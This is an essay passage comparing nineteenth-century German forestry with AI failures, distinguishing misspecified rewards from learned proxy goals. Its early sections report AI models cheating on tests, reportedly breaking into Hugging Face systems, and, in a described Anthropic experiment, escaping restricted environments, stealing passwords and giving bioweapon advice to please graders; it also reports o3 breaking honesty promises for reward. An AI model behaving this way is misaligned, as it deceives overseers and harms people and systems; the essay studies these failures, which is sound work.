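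It is less clear whether more capable models cheat more. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents a set of visible tests and kept back a second set that combined the same features as a real user would. All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. Rogero lists two other studies from 2025 and 2026 that mostly found the opposite. These studies count different things, and writing careless code that happens to pass the visible tests is different from looking for the answers.

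Cheating by AI models has become more elaborate. Rogero, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about advanced AI, collects cases from 2026. In June, the software company Cursor examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a programming benchmark and judged that the model had looked up a known solution in 63 percent of the successful ones. In July, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given.

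### Does cheating in training spread?

A model that exploits one faulty test may have learned a trick for that test, or it may have learned to seek high scores in general. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tried to find out which by training a large Claude model on 80 tasks that they knew it could cheat on. The tasks came from Anthropic's real training, so the experiment resembles what might happen if a developer made little effort to prevent cheating.

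The resulting model did much worse things than cheat on programming tests. In simulated security exercises, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole passwords, and attacked outside companies to get an answer key, even after describing those targets as real. It also gave advice on making biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model never attacked anything without permission.

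The model appeared well behaved when there was no obvious grader and misbehaving earned no reward. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research. Ordinary tests of its behaviour therefore gave little warning. The attacks took place in simulations, but the results make it plausible that cheating in training contributed to real incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

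In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI measured the same tendency more directly. They faced a difficulty that also arises in CoinRun. When the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model trying to please the grader behaves just like one trying to do what the developers want, so the researchers had to tell the two apart.

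They did this by changing what the model believed. They wrote many fake documents and gave two copies of the model extra training on them. One copy learned that graders reward finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. They then gave both copies a programming task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

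| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed graders reward finishing | Broke the promise when it believed graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during reinforcement learning. By the end, whether the model did what it had said it would do depended mostly on what it predicted would earn a reward. These were intermediate versions of o3 without safety training, so the figures do not describe the version OpenAI released.

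### Whose mistake is it?

To tell a misspecified objective from a proxy goal, we have to know what reward the behaviour would have earned in training. The robot arm and the CoinRun agent are easy cases. The arm's trick earned a high reward, so the reward was misspecified. The agent earned nothing for running past the coin, so the reward was right and the agent had learned a proxy goal.

It is often unclear whether a model failed because its objective was misspecified or because it learned a proxy goal. Shah and colleagues leave this question open for InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained on people's ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless. The model gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store. Perhaps it had seen few harmful questions in training and had learned the proxy goal of giving an informative answer to anything. But OpenAI had told its raters to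 put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the reward was misspecified. One of the model's creators guessed that the raters had disagreed with one another.

Reward hacking raises the same difficulty, and researchers disagree about what the term covers. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an online post, discusses a definition under which a model can hack only the reward it was trained on, so diagnosing reward hacking requires knowing about the training. Others use the term for any kind of cheating on a test. METR follows the broader usage but notes that o3 received no reward for its scores on METR's tasks. METR thinks the model probably learned in training that cheating was rewarded, and carried the habit over to similar tasks.

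If so, both kinds of failure occurred, one after the other. A faulty reward reinforced cheating during training, and the model learned a proxy goal, something like getting a high score, which it then pursued where no reward was offered. The experiment by Qi and colleagues fits this account well.

Inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the scoring is allowed, also suggests that a model can exploit a faulty reward without learning to behave badly more widely. The reward is as faulty as before and the model still exploits it, but Rogero reports that it learns less bad behaviour in general. Nobody quite understands why this works, and the technique has gaps.

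In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) think the boundary matters less than the size of the gap. They argue that no reward captures exactly what its designers want, and no trained system maximises its reward exactly. Either discrepancy can lead to a Goodhart failure under enough optimisation, and nobody can tell in advance how much is enough. They conclude that developers should limit how strongly they optimise general-purpose systems.

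Their first two claims are hard to dispute, but a gap between the proxy and the true goal does not always lead to a fall in performance on the true goal, as most of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments show. The distinction between a misspecified reward and a wrongly learned goal also matters to anyone trying to repair a system. The CoinRun agent needed levels with the coin in other places, and a better reward would not have helped it. More practice with the same reward would only have made the robot arm better at flipping blocks.

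Both repairs may fail on models that seek the grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues point out that adding more varied tasks works only if the wrong goal sometimes earns a lower reward than the right one. A model that correctly predicts what the grader wants will score well on every task the developers add, so training won't correct its goal.

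## Which version of the forestry story matches which AI failure?

If the forests delivered the wood and only villagers and birds suffered, the story mostly matches the AI failure in which designers leave something out of a reward. If the forests stopped delivering the wood, the planners failed at their own objective. That usually doesn't match the failure in which an AI system learns the wrong goal, because a planner can miss his objective in several ways, and only one of them involves wanting something else.

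In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) applies Scott's story to AI. She concludes that people who optimize a complex system around crude metrics destroy the conditions that sustain it, and she fears that AI developers will do the same by letting one culture, mostly writing in English, dominate their training data. She does not distinguish between kinds of failure in the forest, and she accepts that it died, although the evidence for a general decline is much weaker than that claim requires.

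She also compares the forest with model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models gradually lose variety. This resembles a second crop of spruce on worn-out soil, since each generation depends on what the last one left behind. But model collapse involves neither a misspecified objective nor a proxy goal, because a developer with a perfect reward could still run out of good data.

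### Three questions to ask

Three questions help tell the possible failures apart. Would the harm still have happened if the planners had pursued their stated objective perfectly, knowing all the consequences? Did they themselves consider the outcome a loss? Did they change course when they learned the facts?

If pursuing the objective perfectly would still have done the harm, the objective is at fault. Otherwise the planners may have used a bad measure, believed something false, had bad luck, or actually wanted something else. Whether they regretted the result and changed course helps to separate these explanations, since people who make a mistake are sorry about the result and act differently if they can, which people who wanted the result have no reason to do.

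An online post, *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, similarly defines a Goodhart failure as a case where people change one thing hoping to change another, are disappointed by the result, and then see that they should have intervened differently. By this definition, a planner who got the forest he wanted did not suffer a Goodhart failure, however much he harmed his neighbours.

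| What happened | Would perfect pursuit have done the harm? | Did the planners count it as a loss? | Would the facts have changed their course? | Matching AI failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood yields held, other things suffered | Yes | No, or only a minor one | No | Objective misspecified by omission |
| Planners wanted a lasting yield but steered by the first crop | No | Yes | Yes, once they had a better measure | Objective misspecified by a bad proxy measure |
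| Planners wanted a lasting yield but thought the soil would not change | No | Yes | Yes | False belief, with the right goal |
| Foresters came to want spruce and straight rows for their own sake | No | No | No | Learned proxy goal |

### When the wood held up and other things suffered

A perfectly informed forester told to grow as much wood as possible would still have driven the cattle out of his young plantations. Grazing is therefore a clear case of something the objective left out, as are rare beetles in dead wood. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the same problem in AI rewards that cover only some of what people care about.

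Hollow trees are a less clear case. If the birds that nested in them saved more timber than could have been grown in the trees' place, a perfectly informed forester would have kept some of them for the timber alone, and felling them all was a mistake even by the planners' standard. If the birds saved less than that, their loss harmed only values that the planners' objective left out.

How bad an omission is depends on what we compare the result with. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth distinguishes two losses from maximizing a proxy. The ideal loss is measured against the best result anyone could have achieved, and the actual loss against the starting situation.

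The earlier land example calculates welfare by adding the square roots of the areas under timber and grazing. Planting everything with timber gives a welfare of 10 and an even split gives 14.1, so the ideal loss is 4.1. The land started with 10 hectares of timber and 90 of grazing, which gave a welfare of 12.6, so the actual loss is 2.6.

Suppose half of the land had been ruined before the planners arrived, leaving 5 hectares of usable timber and 45 of grazing. Welfare would then start at only 8.9. Planting timber everywhere would raise it to 10, so people would be better off than before, even though they would lose all their grazing and could have had 14.1. Historians may therefore see the same result as a gain or a loss, and both can be right, depending on whether they compare it with the brush and heath of 1800 or with the best possible forest.

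Neth proposes a condition for each comparison. Maximizing a proxy falls short of the best outcome if every best outcome includes more than the minimum of something the proxy ignores. Maximizing it eventually leaves people worse off than they started if something it ignores matters so much that no state without that thing is as good as the present one. The German woods plausibly met the weaker condition. Whether they met the stronger one depends on how badly a particular wood was damaged, and on whether we judge by the treasury's interests or the villagers'.

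### Whose loss was it?

In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) illustrates a misspecified reward with King Midas, who wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold and loses his food and his daughter. The wish misstates his own preferences. If instead only his neighbours' food had turned to gold, and he had known it would and thought the gold was worth it, the wish would have stated his preferences accurately. His neighbours' objection would then be to what he wanted.

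Saxony was closer to this second Midas. Its officials had knowingly ranked grazing, litter and berries below wood, and the compensation law of 1832 put a price on the legal rights that landowners ended. But the law gave nothing to people who had used the woods only by permission, so their losses were not counted.

On one definition, an objective is misspecified when it differs from what its designers want. The loss of grazing does not show that the Saxon objective was misspecified in this sense, because the officials wanted timber more than grazing. But if we think state forests should have served the whole population, the objective was wrong from the start. The facts are the same in both descriptions, so choosing between them depends on who was entitled to set the objective.

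The difference affects what would have helped. A planner who has overlooked something needs information. The deputies who debated fallen branches in the Rhine Province already had plenty of information about poor families, some of it from one another, but they voted for the harsh wording anyway. The families needed a vote or a legal title. Similarly, a better reward model would help a company that fails to foresee that its chatbot will upset lonely users, but a company that foresees this and decides the extra subscriptions are worth more would not use it.

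Neth compares the things people care about to parties bargaining over fixed resources. A proxy represents only some of the parties, and a reasonable bargain would not leave the others with nothing. He offers this as a rough justification for his weaker condition. In the case of the forests, the comparison was almost literal, because the people who gathered branches took no part in the bargaining.

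Schmer-Galunder raises the same issue when she asks whether machine learning researchers should have the authority to define human values for many different societies. She wants the affected communities to have more say in interpreting their own values and accountability to extend across generations. Hartig would have agreed about accountability to later generations, but he let the forest administration decide what counted as an advantage for them.

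### Steering by the first crop

Suppose the planners wanted a lasting yield. Scott quotes their aim as the "greatest possible constant volume of wood", and a yield that drops after the first crop is not constant. But the planners couldn't wait through three rotations before deciding what to plant, so they needed something they could observe sooner.

The American forester and wildlife ecologist Aldo Leopold, who spent the autumn of 1935 in Germany and Czechoslovakia, traces the enthusiasm for spruce to a discovery he credits to Cotta (*Deer and Dauerwald in Germany*, 1936). By his account, Cotta found around 1810 that many slender, slow-growing spruces together produce more wood per hectare than the fewer trees of a natural forest. Cotta is a strange starting point for what Germans later named the spruce mania, because he called the preference for pure stands a prejudice. Still, if Leopold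 was right about the discovery, it concerned the growth of a standing crop, which is poor evidence about the next crop.

Planners who chose their trees this way were using early growth as a proxy for lasting yield. This proxy can fail on heavy clay. The old root channels drained the soil for the first spruces and would have done the same for later crops, so the height of the first trees was a good guide to later yields until the channels filled. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this type of failure, in which someone intervenes on a shared cause of the proxy and the goal, weakening the link between them.

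They also warn against estimating a relationship before anyone has optimized the system and relying on it afterwards. The yield tables had this weakness. Foresters based the early ones on trees that had grown in unreformed woods, and when the research stations began measuring in the 1870s, few second crops of planted spruce were old enough to be much use.

Higgins, Gillett and Ross (2024) argue that psychologists choosing what to measure face a trade-off between how easy a measure is to read and how good a guide it is. Foresters faced the same trade-off. A forester needed only the height and age of the trees to find a site class. Digging pits to examine the drainage would have told him more about the next crop, but it would have taken far longer, and the results would have been harder to summarize in a table.

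In this version the planners did fail at their own objective, and the matching AI failure is still reward misspecification. The robot arm that flipped the red block also failed to do what its designers wanted, but it earned a high reward, which is how we know that the reward was wrong.

### A wrong belief about the soil

A planner may also have the right target but be wrong about the world, which differs from using a bad measure. Suppose two foresters must choose between spruce and a mixed wood on the same land. The mixed wood yields 900 cubic metres per hectare in every rotation. Spruce yields 1,000 in the first rotation but only 700 in the second and third, because it damages the soil.

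The forester with the bad measure has orders to plant whatever gives the most wood in the first rotation, so he plants spruce. Telling him about the soil changes nothing, because his orders do not depend on it, so somebody has to rewrite them.

The forester with the false belief has orders to get the most wood over three rotations. He also plants spruce, because he thinks the soil will stay the same and expects 3,000 cubic metres from spruce against 2,700 from the mixed wood. When he learns that spruce will give only 2,400, he switches to the mixed wood without needing new orders.

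| Cubic metres per hectare | First rotation | Three rotations, soil unchanged | Three rotations, soil damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spruce | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| Mixed wood | 900 | 2,700 | 2,700 |

If the later spruce crops lost only 10 percent, three rotations of spruce would still give 2,800 cubic metres, and the well-informed forester would plant it, knowingly damaging the soil, because his orders concern only the total volume of wood. The objective therefore leaves out soil damage when the loss is below 15 percent, but above that, planting spruce is a mistake by the objective's own measure. Which AI failure the forests resemble can therefore depend on the size of the decline, which is still in dispute.

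The AI counterpart of the false belief would be an agent trained to grow wood in a simulated forest where the soil never changes. Its reward would be the total wood grown over 300 years, which is exactly what the designers want, and the agent could learn to pursue that. It would still plant spruce in a real forest, because the simulation was wrong about the soil. The designers should fix the simulation and keep the reward.

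Cotta, at least, did not believe that soil stays constant, although Scott writes that forestry assumed everything to be constant except what directly affected the yield and cost of the chosen species. Cotta wrote that soil improves when nobody uses the forest, stays in a natural balance under orderly use, and gets poorer under faulty use. This is hard to square with his gloomier remark that even the best management makes a used forest poorer. If foresters shared Cotta's view of soil, they made the more specific mistake of taking one crop of spruce after another to be orderly use.

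Cotta also described how such a mistake could last. Writers who spent little time in the woods copied one another's one-sided experiences until these became articles of faith that nobody dared to contradict. Such a belief starts to work like a goal, because new facts no longer change what people do.

### Did foresters come to want straight rows?

Scott writes that the uniform forest was meant to make management easier but soon became "a powerful aesthetic". Inspectors reviewed a forest the way an officer reviews troops on parade, and a forest guard whose section looked untidy could expect trouble. Crews cleared undergrowth and fallen branches to keep the forest neat. If foresters grew attached to this order and kept seeking it even when it reduced the wood they harvested, they had learned a proxy goal.

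*Optimization Is Not All You Need* (2026) describes how that might happen. Once people have remade a practice so that it can be measured by a metric, the practice becomes oriented towards the metric. The essay is about university audits and machine learning benchmarks, so it supports the idea for forests only by analogy.

For the guard, though, neatness was simply what his superiors rewarded. If he tidied up to please the inspector, he was responding to a faulty reward, as the robot arm did. To show that he had come to want neatness itself, we would have to find him tidying woods that nobody inspected, knowing that it reduced the yield. That would be the equivalent of moving the coin in CoinRun. Scott's remarks show that the service rewarded order, but not that foresters would have sought it without the reward. Osterheld, who deceived his supervisor to save trees with woodpecker holes, clearly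 wouldn't have.

There is better evidence that foresters cared about wood. Before the spruce mania, they had planted birch to escape the timber shortage, a practice that a later writer mocked as "Betulamanie". They gave up birch once spruce looked more promising. Because they switched so easily, they probably cared about timber rather than either species.

Some of them later gave up pure spruce and pine too. Leopold dates the first departure from pure stands at Bärenthoren, a forest in Anhalt, to 1884. Bärenthoren became the model for *Dauerwald*, or permanent forest, in which foresters fell selected trees and let the forest reseed itself instead of clearing whole stands. According to Leopold, later crops of spruce failed to match the first, and from 1918 German foresters came to accept that mixed forest was superior. By the time of his visit, he writes, the law required the main principles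 of Dauerwald.

The case for Dauerwald rested on yield. A survey published in 1934 found that Bärenthoren was growing twice as fast as the standard tables predicted for such land. Some of the extra growth was probably the forest recovering from litter raking and grazing, since the last rights to do either there were bought out only in 1857. But even if the foresters overestimated Dauerwald's yield, someone who valued spruce for its own sake would not have given it up because of a growth figure.

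A legal requirement in Germany in 1935 is poor evidence of what individual foresters believed. The law also came decades after Gayer's warning. Foresters who secretly wanted spruce would have delayed the change like this, but so would foresters who trusted the research plots or discounted the future.

Deer are another explanation, and they were Leopold's main subject. Owners fed deer through the winter and kept so many for hunting that young broadleaved trees seldom survived without fences. Even Bärenthoren had one deer per 3.6 hectares and had to fence in its beeches. The Saxon forest of Bärenfels cut its deer by two-thirds between 1919 and 1935, and the share of its spruce stems with bark stripped by deer fell from 75 percent to zero. An owner who heard the case for beech and went on planting spruce may therefore have been protecting his hunting.

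Whether people changed course is therefore less decisive than it looks, because someone can accept the facts and still carry on for an aim he hasn't mentioned. On this evidence, some inspectors and their guards may have learned a proxy goal, but the forest service as a whole does not fit that description.

Declining spruce yields would show that the planners missed their objective, but we would need further evidence to show that they were skilfully achieving a different one. A CoinRun agent can miss the coin by falling into a pit or by running skilfully past the coin to the end of the level, and it has learned a different goal only in the second case.

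### Is "proxy" too easy an explanation?

John, Caldwell and colleagues call proxy failure an inherent risk in any system that pursues goals in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023). Some critics think the idea explains less than it seems to. Fernández-Dols objects in *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies* (2024) that most proxies try to translate vague goals into precise measures, which is impossible. In his view, a proxy "succeeds" when a social system is willing to keep up the illusion of having reached its goal.

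This objection is weak for timber, because a constant volume of wood is a clear goal and a forester with good records can check whether the second crop supplied as much as the first. It is stronger against Hartig's promise to posterity. No figure could settle whether foresters kept that promise, because people disagree about what counts as an advantage. An administration that reported only its timber could easily persuade itself that it had kept the promise.

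Pernu (2024), in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, argues that whether a proxy fails depends on how wide a view the observer takes. The Saxon forests support this, since they looked like a success to the treasury in 1893 and a problem to the finance ministry in the 1920s. But once we fix a goal, a place and a period, there is usually an answer to whether the proxy failed, even if we lack the records to find it.

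Neth, by contrast, thinks proxies explain many failures, and he argues against maximizing them. His paper sets out what has to be true for that explanation to work. In the proof he takes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, the optimizer gives up something the proxy leaves out to get more of what the proxy measures. Grazing fits this well, because former pasture now grew wood. Soil nitrogen fits partly, because the first crop used it to grow but then locked some of it up in undecayed needles.

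The proof does not apply to the wet clay, because nobody traded drainage for timber there. The soil drained less well as the old root channels filled up, but this side effect did not make the first spruces grow faster or benefit the planners in any other way. Manheim and Garrabrant's category includes such a case, but we can't use the proof to argue that maximizing timber was bound to ruin the soil.

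Neth also admits that his model attributes every change to the optimizer. In practice, things may get worse because of natural disasters or other people, and it is hard to tell which cause is responsible. Saxony, for example, had coal smoke, dry summers and generations of litter raking. Outside interference can also limit the damage, because it keeps the optimizer from driving everything it ignores to the minimum. Villagers who went on grazing cattle illegally probably preserved a few of the open, mixed patches that the plan would have removed.

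It seems better to keep the term "proxy failure" for cases like the forester who knows the soil is changing but still needs new orders before he will plant something else. We could also apply it to the forester who wrongly thought the soil would stay the same, by calling his predicted yield a proxy for the real one. But then every mistake about the future would be a proxy failure, and the term would no longer help anyone work out what to repair.

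### Where the comparison breaks down

AI designers are separate from the system they train, so they can change the reward, retrain the system and see what changes. German foresters filled both roles. Cotta helped define good forestry, trained the people who practised it, and criticised the results. We have no separate record of the reward to compare with the foresters' behaviour, so we have to infer what they wanted from textbooks, laws and memoirs, whose authors had reputations to protect.

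Which AI failure the forestry story matches depends on what we choose to treat as the trained system, and the history does not settle that choice. If the treasury is the designer and the forest guards are the trained system, neatness at inspection looks like part of a faulty reward. If the whole service is the trained system, neatness looks more like a goal it had picked up.

An AI system in training may also make millions of attempts, each followed by a reward, while a forester who planted spruce at 25 would die before it was ready to fell. If the forest service did learn a goal from experience, it could hardly have learned it from final harvests. Examinations, inspections and promotions happened much more often, and foresters would have learned from them to please their examiners and inspectors.

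The most practical remedy also fails when feedback is slow. Neth suggests maximizing a proxy only until things start to get worse, then stopping to construct a better one. Suppose that in 1817 foresters began converting one-eightieth of a forest to spruce each year, and that they could judge a second crop by its height at 30 years. They would replant the first plot in 1897 and get their first reliable reading in 1927. By then they would have converted the entire forest, and three-eighths of it would already be growing a second crop.

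AI developers usually find out much sooner than foresters did whether a system is doing what they wanted, and they can train another one. But Neth points out that they also apply far more optimization than people usually can, and may deploy the result across the whole planet at once. German forestry took most of a century to spread to India and the United States, and foresters in each place could see at least some of what had gone wrong elsewhere. Some effects of AI may also be slow to appear, such as what happens to a profession whose beginners no longer do the routine work. Developers will have much the same difficulty with those effects as a Saxon forester in 1850, who could not yet see how his planting would turn out.
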